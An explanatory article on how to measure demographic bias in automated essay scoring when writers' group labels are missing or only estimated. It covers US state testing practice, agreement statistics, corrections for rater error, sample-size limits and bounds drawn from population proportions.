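# Fairness of automated essay scoring across demographic groups when student characteristics are unknown or only estimated

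## How machines score essays and why the writer's group is often unknown

In automated essay scoring, a computer scores essays, usually with a model that has learned to predict the scores human raters would give. Such a program can agree well with human raters across a whole test and still treat some groups of students differently, for example by giving one ethnic group's essays lower scores than human raters do. To check for this, an analyst needs a group label for each writer, such as sex, ethnicity or language background. Many essay collections lack these labels, so analysts have to use substitutes, such as the percentage of each group in a state or school, guesses from names and addresses, or the essays alone.

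Ellis Page began the field in the 1960s with Project Essay Grade, a program that predicted human scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Testing organizations later built engines, such as e-rater and IntelliMetric, that measured many more properties of the language (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). Neural networks, which derive their own measurements from the text, followed in the 2010s. General language models such as GPT and Claude came into use after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

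### Use in large tests

By 2026 machines gave most of the final scores for written answers in several US state testing programmes. The Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026) says Ohio completed its move to machine scoring in spring 2018. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that machines alone scored about 90 per cent of essays on New Jersey's state tests the previous year. The contractor for the state's new 2026 tests expected to send about a quarter of responses to human scorers. There is no exact national count. *STAAR and AI*, from ESC Region 13, a regional education service centre in Texas, says more than 21 states besides Texas have used scoring engines. *Automated scoring 5 things to know and a history lesson*, from Pearson, which sells such engines, names 13. Both also list the GRE, GMAT and TOEFL, which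 universities use in admissions, and the GED, a high-school equivalency test.

Texas has used an automated scoring engine since December 2023, and the practice is now publicly disputed. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), a spokesperson for the state agency said that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Schools asked for 64,489 rescores of reading answers in spring 2026, and human rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58 per cent of the scores that were raised, and humans had given the rest. These figures are not an error rate, because districts choose which answers to contest. Dallas limited its requests because it paid $50 for every test whose score did not rise. The human share of 42 per cent is still striking because humans review only about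 a quarter of answers, though they tend to get the harder cases.

### From human scores to a model

The Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process* describes a typical sequence. Students first answer a new question that does not count towards their results. Teachers read the answers and pick examples of each score on the rubric, which states what earns each score. Human scorers train on those examples and score all the answers. A random sample of 2,500 answers, representative of the state's students, gets a second human score, and a third scorer settles every disagreement.

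The contractor then fits the model to 2,000 of those answers and holds back about 500. Agreement on the 2,000 would overstate how well the model scores new writing, because the model was fitted to match those scores. The held-out answers give a better guide. Once the real test begins, human scorers also check the first 500 answers and a quarter of the answers over the testing period.

Texas uses much the same process and bars human scorers who fail a qualifying set of answers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The state also refits the engine to answers from the current year's students and rescores everything. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows that the engine supplied the final score for 71.8 per cent of 9.69 million responses. Human raters scored the rest: a random tenth or so, answers with odd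 vocabulary or score patterns, and answers for which a separate statistical model predicted that the engine's score was likely to differ from a human's.

Agencies judge the result with a few standard statistics. Exact agreement is the percentage of essays to which two scorers give the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also takes account of how far apart the scorers are:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

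Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays to which one scorer gave $i$ and the other gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance if each scorer kept the same distribution of scores but assigned them independently of the other. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The measure equals 1 when the scorers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

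The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares average scores rather than scores on individual essays. It is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which makes tests with different scales comparable. On one third-grade question worth two points, Texas raters averaged 0.81 and the engine averaged 0.91. The standard deviation was about 0.75, so the engine's average was 0.13 standard deviations higher. Texas allows an SMD of up to 0.15 in either direction, and for essays it requires a QWK of at least 0.70.

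The engine's QWK with the final human score ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 on the random sample of essays and from 0.38 to 0.76 on the essays with low predicted agreement. Human raters also disagree often. Texas raters score ideas and language conventions separately, and two raters agreed exactly on each score only 60 to 74 per cent of the time.

### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of scorer measures features of the text and weights them. In its simplest form the predicted score is a sum,

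$$\hat{s} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is a measurement such as essay length or spelling errors per hundred words, and fitting the model means choosing the weights $b$ that best reproduce the human scores. The Texas engine draws on measured features of this sort (syntax, spelling, paragraphing, sentence variety) along with features that capture meaning, and it combines two models for each score. An analyst can inspect the weights in a simple feature model and see, for instance, how much it rewards length. Feature models often do worse on kinds of writing that were absent from their training essays, as Li and colleagues note.

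A fine-tuned neural network starts from a model already trained on a large body of general text. Developers then adjust its internal weights, often many millions of them, until its output matches human scores on a set of essays. No one chooses the features it uses or can easily list them afterwards. According to *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025), BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the first network of the now-dominant transformer design to score essays, and large-scale assessments already use such models. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) recounts that early neural scorers agreed with human raters more closely than feature models did, especially on longer and more complex essays.

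The newest approach needs no scored essays. A user gives a general language model the rubric and the essay and asks for a score. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that because the model generates the score as text, the score can shift with the wording of the instructions and the settings that control how the model produces words. Across 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. They declined to calculate an average because the studies reported agreement in such different ways. Officials in Texas and New Jersey stress that their engines are not generative models of this kind. The categories overlap, since developers can also fine-tune a general language model on scored essays.

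The possible sources of group differences in scores depend on the type of model. A feature model or a fine-tuned network learns from a particular set of human scores and can reproduce their flaws. It may also score essays poorly for groups with few essays in the training set. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that the training sample may not represent the students who later take the test. An instructed language model does not depend on local raters, but its scores reflect general training text that the testing agency did not choose.

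### Score gaps and bias

A test's construct is the set of knowledge and skills it is meant to measure. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, call a test fair when differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. An influence is construct-irrelevant if it affects the score without being part of the construct, so which influences qualify depends on the test. In an English test, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage over people who grew up with another script, and the paper treats that advantage as legitimate because reading English is part of what the test measures. Essay length is harder to classify. Better writers tend to write more, so length predicts human scores well and partly reflects fluency, but a model that relied mainly on length would reward padding.

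A score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores from the same scorer, human or machine. The machine–human difference is the machine score minus the human score for the same essays, so a negative value means the machine scored lower. When this difference varies by group, the machine shows bias relative to human scores.

Suppose human raters score 1,000 essays from 0 to 6. Group A wrote 900 of them and group B wrote 100, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Two automated scoring engines then score the same essays.

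| Scorer | Group A average | Group B average | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Engine 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Engine 2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Engine 1 matches the human score on 70 per cent of essays in each group, and its one-point differences are above the human score as often as below it. Its average scores for the two groups differ by half a point, but its average difference from the human score is zero for both. The gap between the groups alone is not evidence that the engine is biased. Group B may have had less teaching in writing, in which case the scores reflect a real difference in skill.

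Engine 2 scores group A exactly as Engine 1 does. In group B, it matches the human score on 60 per cent of essays and gives the other 40 per cent one point too few, for an average machine–human difference of −0.4. Because group B is only a tenth of the sample, the overall statistics barely change. Exact agreement falls from 70 to 69 per cent, and QWK is about 0.87 for both engines if the misses fall evenly across the score range. The overall SMD is −0.04, far inside the Texas limit. For group B alone, the SMD is about −0.38, more than twice the limit, but QWK is still about 0.83, high enough to pass. Analysts therefore need to compare average machine and human scores within each group, as well as agreement.

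None of this shows whether Engine 2 or the human raters are wrong about group B. The usual reference point is the true score, which is the average score an essay would get from very many qualified raters. If the raters who read group B's essays were unusually lenient, Engine 2 could be closer to the true scores than they were. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If most qualified raters mark down a dialect that has nothing to do with the skill being scored, the true score includes that penalty. An engine that reproduced the penalty exactly would show a machine–human difference of zero.

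### Why group labels are missing

Every calculation for group B depended on knowing which 100 essays belonged to it. The organization that holds this information often does not release it. Madnani and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Educational Testing Service, wanted to demonstrate software for checking fairness, but they could not share data with real demographics because it was proprietary. They instead took public essays without demographic data from a 2012 competition and invented a native language for each writer.

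Anonymization is another common reason the writer's group is unknown. Owners of student essays normally remove names, schools and places before publishing them, so that nobody can identify a child. This also removes the clues an analyst might have used to estimate the writers' groups.

Background questions are often optional in tests that adults take for admission or employment. Candidates who answer them may differ from those who skip them, so data from only those who answer can misrepresent the whole group. The law also restricts what background information some organizations may collect.

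A scoring company may never receive students' demographic information. A school can send an essay and a rubric to a commercial service and get back a score without sharing the student's records. The company can then measure overall agreement with human scores but cannot compare its errors across groups. The school has the records to make that comparison but may have no human scores. Information about writers can also be missing from research, and 12 of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues gathered did not make clear whether the writers were using their first or second language.

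An essay-scoring engine can score demographic groups differently even when it isn't given the writer's group. It bases its scores on spelling, vocabulary, sentence patterns and length, which can all vary with a writer's background.

### Four situations

The conclusions an analyst can draw depend on which information is still available. When students' group labels are known, the analyst can compare groups directly. Texas, for example, could report its 2024 results separately for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and white students, for economically disadvantaged students, and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Every essay question met the state's criteria in every group. One of the eight two-point short-answer questions missed the criterion for exact agreement for boys and for emergent bilingual students.

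Sometimes the analyst knows only the proportion of students in each group. For example, they might know that 30 per cent of a school's students are Latino, but not which students wrote which essays. They can still compare schools with different proportions. Using such school-level figures to draw conclusions about the groups themselves is called ecological inference, and it requires assumptions that the analyst cannot confirm from those figures.

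When students' names, addresses or schools are still on file, analysts can use them as proxies to estimate each student's demographic group. They can then compare scores across groups roughly as they would if the groups were known. However, wrong estimates mix students from different groups together, and these errors may be more common for some kinds of student than for others.

Without any group information, an analyst can examine only the essays and the engine. The analyst can change one feature of an essay, such as its spelling or dialect, and see whether the score changes, or test how heavily the engine depends on length. Such experiments can expose a construct-irrelevant influence on scores, but they cannot measure how much any actual group of students gains or loses by it, because that also depends on how often the feature occurs in each group's writing.

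## Measuring group differences when each writer's group is known

Methods that work without group labels are meant to estimate what an analyst could calculate directly if every essay had a group label, a human score and a machine score. Even with complete records, the usual statistics can give conflicting results for the same scoring engine, and one common method can show bias where there is none.

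### The standardized difference for one group

The basic calculation applies the SMD to the essays of a single group $g$:

$$\text{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar{M}_g - \bar{H}_g}{s_g}$$

Here $\bar{M}_g$ and $\bar{H}_g$ are the group's average machine and human scores, and $s_g$ is a standard deviation. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed a pooled standard deviation, computed from the average of the variances of the group's human and machine scores. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, suggested that the human standard deviation alone may be better when machine scores replace human ones.

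Suppose human raters give a group's essays an average of 3.00 and an engine gives them an average of 3.10. The standard deviation is 1.00 for the human scores and 0.80 for the machine scores, because predicted scores tend to bunch around the middle of the scale. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1.00^2 + 0.80^2)/2} \approx 0.91$, which makes the SMD +0.11. Dividing the 0.10 difference by the human standard deviation instead gives +0.10.

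Another version compares the group's standing among all students on the human scores with its standing on the machine scores. The analyst converts each human score to its distance from the overall human average, in standard deviations, and does the same separately for the machine scores. If both sets of scores average 3.50 across all students, with the same standard deviations as before, the group's average is (3.00 − 3.50)/1.00 = −0.50 on the human scores and (3.10 − 3.50)/0.80 = −0.50 on the machine scores, so the difference is zero.

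*Evaluation Metrics*, part of the manual for RSMTool, the free software that Madnani and colleagues presented, calls this figure the difference between standardized means. The developers adopted it for group comparisons in version 7.0 because the pooled figure was very sensitive to the distribution of scores. It suits a test that rescales its machine scores before reporting them. If the machine score goes straight to the student and counts towards a fixed cut score, students actually receive the extra tenth of a point, and this measure hides it.

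### The 0.15 and 0.10 limits

Williamson and colleagues proposed that the SMD should stay within 0.15 of zero for all essays together and within 0.10 of zero for each subgroup. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) confirms the 0.15 limit and its wide use, and Texas applies the same figure. Johnson and McCaffrey confirm the 0.10 limit. In their experience the subgroup SMD is the most common fairness check, and a recent competition to score answers from the main US national assessment required no other. Williamson and colleagues had also suggested three checks without numerical targets: whether, across groups, machine and human scores are equally closely related, test scores are equally reliable, and machine scores predict some outside measure equally well.

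Both limits are conventions. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point, an SMD of −0.10 is equivalent to one essay in ten losing a point. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the score is used to decide. The Educational Testing Service's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) treats no single threshold as generally right and ties the choice to the test's design, its uses and the harm that wrong inferences could do. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machine scores that complement human scoring on high-stakes tests. When the machine score is used alone, as it now is for most answers in several US states, there is no human score to reduce the effect of its errors.

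### Three regression measures

The SMD combines several possible faults in one number. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, separated these faults with three regressions. They used 26,710 spoken answers to an English test rather than essays, but the measures apply to any answer with both a human and a machine score. The answers came from equal numbers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish speakers, and human raters scored each one from 1 to 4.

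Overall score accuracy concerns the size of the errors, regardless of direction. The analyst squares each machine–human score difference, $(M-H)^2$, and calculates the share of variance in the squared differences that group membership explains. A large share means the engine is less accurate for some groups than for others.

Overall score difference is the share of the variance in the signed error $M-H$ that group membership explains. Because the error is signed, positive and negative errors that cancel within a group do not add to the measured difference. The SMD measures something similar.

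Conditional score difference compares students from different groups who have the same human score. The analyst first predicts $M-H$ from the human score alone and then adds the group:

$$M - H = a + cH + b_g + \text{error}$$

The term $b_g$ is a separate constant for each group. The measure is the extra share of variance the model explains once it includes $b_g$.

The share of variance explained by group membership depends on group size, so it is easy to misread. In the earlier example, Engine 2 underscored group B by 0.4 points, but group membership explains only about 5 per cent of the variance in the engine's errors because group B wrote just a tenth of the essays. If group B had written half the essays, the same underscoring would explain about 13 per cent. An analyst therefore needs the group constants as well as the overall share.

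Loukina and colleagues tried the measures on four invented scorers with known faults. One gave random scores. Two added random noise to the human score, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. The fourth predicted the score from the speaker's home country and test country, without using the answer. The researchers fitted each scorer to three quarters of the answers and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of variance that native language explained, with a dash where the effect was not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

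| Invented scorer | Correlation with human scores | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 2.0% | 18.9% | – |
| Human score plus small noise | 0.97 | – | 1.2% | – |
| Human score plus larger noise | 0.83 | 0.3% | 5.8% | – |
| Countries only | 0.44 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The scorer that used only countries is plainly unfair, yet it has the smallest overall score difference of the four. It gives everyone roughly the average score for their region, so each group's errors nearly cancel. A strong writer who speaks Japanese loses marks and a weak writer who speaks German gains them, which the conditional measure detects. The random scorer shows the reverse pattern. It ignores language, so two writers with the same human score have the same expected error. But it gives every group the same average, so it overscores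 groups that human raters scored low and underscores groups that they scored high.

The scorer with the larger noise has a milder form of the same problem. It had no information about native language, but it scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both outside the 0.10 limit. (The paper calls these figures SMDs, but they are differences between standardized means.) Human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. A model fitted to noisy information pulls its predictions towards the overall average, so it scores high-scoring groups too low and low-scoring groups too high. When Loukina and colleagues took 450 answers per language with identical distributions of human scores, the difference fell below 0.02 for every scorer except the one based on countries. This scorer's errors therefore came from the groups'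 different score distributions rather than from anything peculiar to German speech, and the remedy is an engine that is more accurate at the ends of the scale.

With real engines, improving one measure made another worse. A scoring engine trained on all six languages correlated with human scores at 0.71, and native language explained 1.7 per cent of the variance by the overall measure and 6.2 per cent by the conditional one. Training a separate model for each language removed the significant overall difference but raised the conditional figure to 13.5 per cent. Removing the 43 of 77 features that varied most with language among speakers with the same human score cut the conditional figure to 3.0 per cent, but raised the overall figure to 4.5 per cent and lowered the correlation to 0.67.

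Loukina and colleagues do not rank the measures in principle, but they argue that an engine that fails the conditional measure would be unacceptable for a high-stakes international test, because the test's purpose is to compare people across countries. That argument holds if students with the same human score have the same skill, but they often do not.

### Why matching on human scores can mislead

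A human score is the true score plus the rater's chance error, $H = T + e$. Its reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in human scores that comes from true scores, and it equals the correlation between two raters' scores for the same essays. If $r$ is the reliability within each group and $\mu_g$ is the group's average, the expected true score of a student with human score $H$ is

$$E[T \mid H, g] = rH + (1-r)\mu_g.$$

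The formula is exact when true scores and rater errors follow normal distributions. It accounts for the fact that unusually high scores are partly luck, and what counts as unusually high depends on the group. A score of 4 is further above average in a group that averages 3.0 than in one that averages 3.5, so luck probably contributed more to it in the first group.

Suppose $r$ is 0.7, groups A and B average 3.5 and 3.0, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Among students with a human score of 4, the expected true score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 3.85 in group A and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 3.70 in group B. An engine that measured true scores perfectly would therefore give group B 0.15 less on average than group A at the same human score, and would appear to underscore group B by 0.15 standard deviations. This gap equals $(1-r)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, so it is the same at every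 human score and does not shrink with a larger sample. Comparing the plain averages gives the right answer here, because chance errors cancel across a whole group and the average machine–human difference is zero for both groups.

The simulations could not reveal this problem because Loukina and colleagues built the noisy scorers from the human scores, including each rater's chance errors. They said they were treating human scores as the gold standard. A real engine has only the answer, so it cannot reproduce a rater's chance errors.

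This effect may therefore account for a good part of the published results for the real engine. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.66. If that is the reliability of the human scores, a perfect engine would show a conditional difference of 0.34 times the gap between two groups' average human scores. The table compares that prediction with the published estimates for the engine trained on all languages, in score points relative to Spanish speakers.

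| Native language | Gap in average human score | Published conditional difference | Predicted for a perfect engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | not significant | −0.06 |
| Korean | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Chinese | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | −0.33 | −0.21 |

The match is close except for Japanese speakers, for whom another factor may also contribute. The prediction is rough because reliability within a single language group is lower than 0.66, which would make the predicted differences larger, while an engine whose scores bunch towards the middle would make them smaller. Repeating the analysis on groups with identical human scores, as Loukina and colleagues did, does not avoid this problem, because it also matches writers on the same noisy measure.

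### Corrections based on true scores

Johnson and McCaffrey criticize the conditional measure for this reason and propose comparing students with equal true scores. Nobody can observe a true score, but an analyst can estimate how much rater error there is from essays that two people scored. With $N_2$ such essays, the variance of the error is

$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{1}{2N_2}\sum (H_1 - H_2)^2.$$

Errors-in-variables regression uses that estimate to repair the comparison. In ordinary regression, the adjusted difference between groups B and A is

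$$(\bar{M}_B - \bar{M}_A) - k(\bar{H}_B - \bar{H}_A),$$

where $k$ is the amount by which the machine score rises for each extra human point within a group. For the perfect engine above, rater error weakens $k$ from 1 to 0.7. The adjusted difference is −0.5 − 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.15, the false bias again. Subtracting the error variance from the variance of the human scores restores $k$ to 1, and the difference becomes zero.

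Their other proposal, a structural equation model, treats the human and machine scores as separate imperfect measures of one hidden true score. The analyst fits the model twice, first holding the relation between machine score and true score the same in every group and then letting it vary, and tests whether the second version fits significantly better. In *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) instead combined the human and machine scores into one figure that summarizes the information both give about the true score, and compared groups at equal values of it.

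The corrections do not always give the same result. Johnson and McCaffrey tested a simple engine on three reading questions with 16,000 to 18,500 answers each. Differences by ethnicity were significant on all three questions under the structural model, but on only two under errors-in-variables regression. On the question where the methods differed, the largest adjusted difference between any two groups was under 0.10 standard deviations. With so many answers, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, so its size needs reporting too. The structural model may be better at detecting small differences, but it also relies more on assumptions about how scores are distributed.

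Johnson and McCaffrey argue that the SMD is not a valid test of whether students with equal true scores get equal machine scores. An engine can meet that standard and still raise a low-scoring group's average by pulling all its predictions towards the middle, which would explain the group whose average rose from 3.00 to 3.10. The SMD is still useful for measuring how much a group gains or loses when a machine replaces human raters, whatever the cause, because that change affects students even if the engine has no fault specific to their group.

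The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) applies the same idea to accuracy:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) equals 1 when the engine predicts true scores perfectly and 0 when it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Unlike quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), PRMSE does not fall just because the human raters were inconsistent. An analyst who calculates it for each group can therefore see whether the engine is less accurate for one of them, without mistaking the raters' errors for the engine's.

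PRMSE is poor at detecting scores that are consistently too high or too low. Under Casabianca and colleagues' formula, if machine scores have the correct average, shifting them all by 0.10 standard deviations of the true score lowers PRMSE by only 0.01. In their simulation with one writing question, a shift of 0.175 standard deviations lowered it from 0.986 to 0.955. A group's scores could therefore be too low by more than the 0.10 limit while its PRMSE remained excellent.

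All these corrections need essays with two human scores, which are usually scarce. Casabianca and colleagues had two scores for 568 of 11,532 test-takers. If 5 per cent of essays have a second score, a group with 150 essays will have about seven or eight double-scored ones, too few to estimate rater error for that group. The analyst then has to assume that raters are equally consistent for all groups. The corrections remove only chance error, so a prejudice that most raters share stays in the true score.

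### Differential item functioning

Test makers have long used another kind of matching to check ordinary questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of doing well on it. In the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, the analyst sorts students into bands by total test score and compares the groups' odds of answering the question correctly within each band. If the question is fair, the odds ratio is 1 in every band. The total score on a 40-question test combines many separate answers, so chance affects it much less than it affects one rater's score.

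DIF analysis of essay scores could expose a bias that the machine and the raters share, which comparisons of machine and human scores cannot do. But it needs a separate measure of writing ability that is accurate and free of that bias, and a test with one or two essays does not supply one. Matching students on their other essay again relies on a single noisy score. It can also hide the bias. If raters penalize a dialect in both essays, the analysis will match students who use it with weaker writers who lost marks for other reasons, and those students' scores will look normal.

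Matching students on other parts of the test helps only partly. The English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied has six writing tasks and 26 multiple-choice reading questions, and the reading questions would give a steadier basis for matching. But students who read equally well do not always write equally well, so a difference that remained after matching on reading could be bias in the essay scores or a real difference in writing.

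Analysts can apply the same logic to the features inside an engine. Differential feature functioning compares the average value of a feature, such as a measure of grammar, among students from different groups who have the same score. Madnani and colleagues' software plots these averages at each score level, and the plots can show which features a suspicious difference comes from. Johnson and McCaffrey use an engine with two features to demonstrate a weakness of this method. When the analyst matches students on the machine score, a bias in one feature can make the other look biased, and an equal bias in both goes unnoticed.

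### How many essays a group needs

Each essay supplies one machine–human difference, and a group's average becomes more precise as the number of essays grows. If machine and human scores have the same standard deviation and correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2(1-\rho)$ in squared standard deviations. To estimate the average to within 0.10 standard deviations with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs

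$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.10}\right)^2 \times 2(1-\rho)$$

essays from the group. A correlation of 0.8 gives about 154. At 0.7 the number rises to 231, and at 0.9 it falls to 77. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes four times as many essays, about 615 at a correlation of 0.8.

Even with 154 essays, the estimate is rough, because its margin of error is as large as the 0.10 subgroup limit. An observed SMD of −0.05 would be consistent with a true value between −0.15 and +0.05. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. With eight groups, ten questions and 154 essays in each comparison, an engine that treated everyone identically would cross the limit about four times by chance.

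Ordinary validation samples are often too small to measure group differences precisely. Ohio holds back about 500 answers per question. A group that makes up a tenth of the state's students would contribute about 50, giving a margin of error of about 0.18 if human and engine scores correlate at 0.8. An unbiased engine would exceed the limit in roughly a quarter of such samples. A group that makes up 2 per cent would contribute about ten answers, and a random sample would need about 7,700 answers to include 154 from that group. *Machines Imitating Humans*, from the US education research organization WestEd, recommends oversampling small groups instead. This is far cheaper, but the agency must know students' groups before it chooses which essays to send to human raters.

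When extra essays are not available, an empirical Bayes analysis can borrow information from the other groups. It uses the results for all groups to estimate how much an engine's real differences tend to vary, and then pulls each group's estimate towards the general pattern. Noisy estimates move furthest. In the simplest version, where differences centre on zero, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat{d}_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_g^2}\, d_g,$$

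where $d_g$ is the observed difference, $SE_g$ is its standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the real differences. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.10 and a group with 40 essays has an observed SMD of −0.20. Its standard error is also about 0.10, so the estimate shrinks to −0.10. The same result from 1,000 essays would shrink only to −0.19.

*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) builds a fairness test on this approach and reports that it performs better than traditional tests in small samples. The test also uses loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of wrong decision. An agency could treat approving a biased engine as a worse mistake than rejecting a fair one, a distinction that a fixed limit of 0.10 ignores. Borrowing information from other groups carries a risk for small groups. If an engine treats one of them much worse than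 all the others, the other groups' results will pull that group's estimate towards zero, and only more essays from that group can correct it.

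## What estimated population proportions can show

The best-known essay collection for testing automated scoring comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. The main published account includes figures for the writers' sex and ethnicity. These figures are estimates for whole states, and nobody outside those states knows which student wrote which essay, so the figures fall short of what a fairness check needs.

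### The ASAP study

In *State-of-the-art automated essay scoring*, Shermis (2014) reported how nine scoring systems performed on 22,029 essays. Six unnamed US states supplied the essays and their human scores from their own tests. Students in grades 7, 8 and 10 wrote the essays in response to eight prompts. The organizers set aside about 60 per cent of them for training and split the rest into two test sets. Shermis concluded that the machines' scores were similar to human scores.

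Because the states supplied no demographic data, Shermis gave percentages estimated mainly from state enrolment statistics for 2009–10. For data set 1, which contains argumentative essays by eighth-graders, the estimates are 51.2 per cent male and 63.8 per cent white. Shermis stated that the study did not evaluate fairness.

The percentages describe the students enrolled in a state, who may differ from the students whose essays are in the data set. Some students miss a test or take an alternative one, and a state may try out a question in only some of its schools. Enrolment statistics cannot show whether the essays are a random sample of the state's students. If they were, the difference would be small. The public part of data set 1 has 1,783 essays, according to *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), and the white share of a random sample that size would usually be within about 2 percentage points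 of the state figure.

The human scores in ASAP also limit what a fairness check could have found. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, points out that raters scored four of the eight data sets only for understanding of a text. A group difference there would concern reading rather than writing. When two raters disagreed on an essay in these four sets, the organizers compared the machines with the higher score. On data set 3, scored from 0 to 3, the two raters averaged 1.79 and 1.73, but the official human score averaged 1.90. An engine that matched the official average would score essays about 0.14 points higher than the two raters did on average.

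That rule could create an apparent group difference by itself. When two raters are one point apart, the higher score is half a point above their average. Raters disagreed on 28 per cent of the answers in data set 3, which accounts for the extra 0.14. If they disagreed on 38 per cent of one group's answers, that group's official scores would be 0.19 above the raters' average. An engine that added 0.14 for everyone would then appear to score that group 0.05 too low.

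Perelman also notes that the original 2012 paper reported no tests of statistical significance, and cites a press report in which Shermis said that major vendors had made leaving them out a condition. Small samples would also have been a problem. The vendors' test sets had 304 to 601 essays each, with an average of 543. A group that made up a tenth of the writers would have supplied about 54 essays per set, around a third of the number needed for even a rough estimate.

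### One average and two unknowns

Suppose an analyst knows the average machine–human difference $D$ for all the essays and the share $p$ of the writers who are white. The two are related by

$$D = p\,d_W + (1-p)\,d_N,$$

where $d_W$ and $d_N$ are the average differences for white and non-white students. The analyst wants to know $d_W$ and $d_N$, but has only one equation for both.

In data set 1, the proportion of white students, $p$, is 0.638 if the enrolment figure holds for the students who wrote the essays. If the overall average difference, $D$, is zero, the engine may treat both groups alike. It may also overscore white students by 0.05 points and underscore the others by 0.088, because 0.638 × 0.05 and 0.362 × 0.088 are both about 0.032 and cancel. The errors would also cancel if they were 0.5 and 0.88 points, or if the engine underscored white students and overscored the others by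 the same amounts. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of $D$ but would not help distinguish between these possibilities.

### The method of bounds

Totals can still rule out some group rates. Duncan and Davis (1953), in *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation*, showed how to find the highest and lowest group rates that are consistent with the totals. Suppose an engine underscores 200 of 1,000 essays (20 per cent), and non-white students wrote 362 of the 1,000 (36.2 per cent). The underscoring rate among non-white students would be zero if white students wrote all 200 underscored essays, and 200/362, or about 55 per cent, if non-white students wrote them all. By the same reasoning, the rate among white students lies between zero and 200/638, or about 31 per cent.

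In general, if the engine underscores a share $u$ of all essays and a group wrote a share $q$ of them, the rate $r$ within the group must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{u-(1-q)}{q}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{u}{q}\right).$$

The formula treats $q$ as exact, so the range has to be wider when $q$ is taken from state enrolment figures. If the non-white share of the students who wrote the essays could be as low as 30 per cent, the upper limit rises from 55 to 67 per cent.

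The same method works for average differences. Suppose the engine scores 20 per cent of essays one point too low and 20 per cent one point too high, and matches the human score on the rest. The overall average difference is zero. If non-white students wrote all the underscored essays and none of the overscored ones, their average difference would be −0.20/0.362, or −0.55. In the opposite case, it would be +0.55. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point, the SMD for non-white students could be more than five times the usual subgroup limit of 0.10 in either direction.

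Bounds become much narrower when the analyst has figures for separate schools and the schools are segregated. For example, suppose that two schools have 100 essays each. At the mostly non-white school, non-white students wrote 95 essays and the engine underscored 20. White students wrote only five essays, so at least 15 of the 20 came from non-white students. At the mostly white school, non-white students wrote five essays and the engine underscored ten. Non-white students wrote between zero and five of those ten. Across both schools, the engine underscored 15 to 25 of the 100 essays by non-white students and 5 to 15 of the 100 by white students. The rate for non-white students is therefore at least as high as the rate for white students. This holds without any assumption about how the engine behaves. With only the combined totals, the rate for either group could be anything from zero to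 30 per cent.

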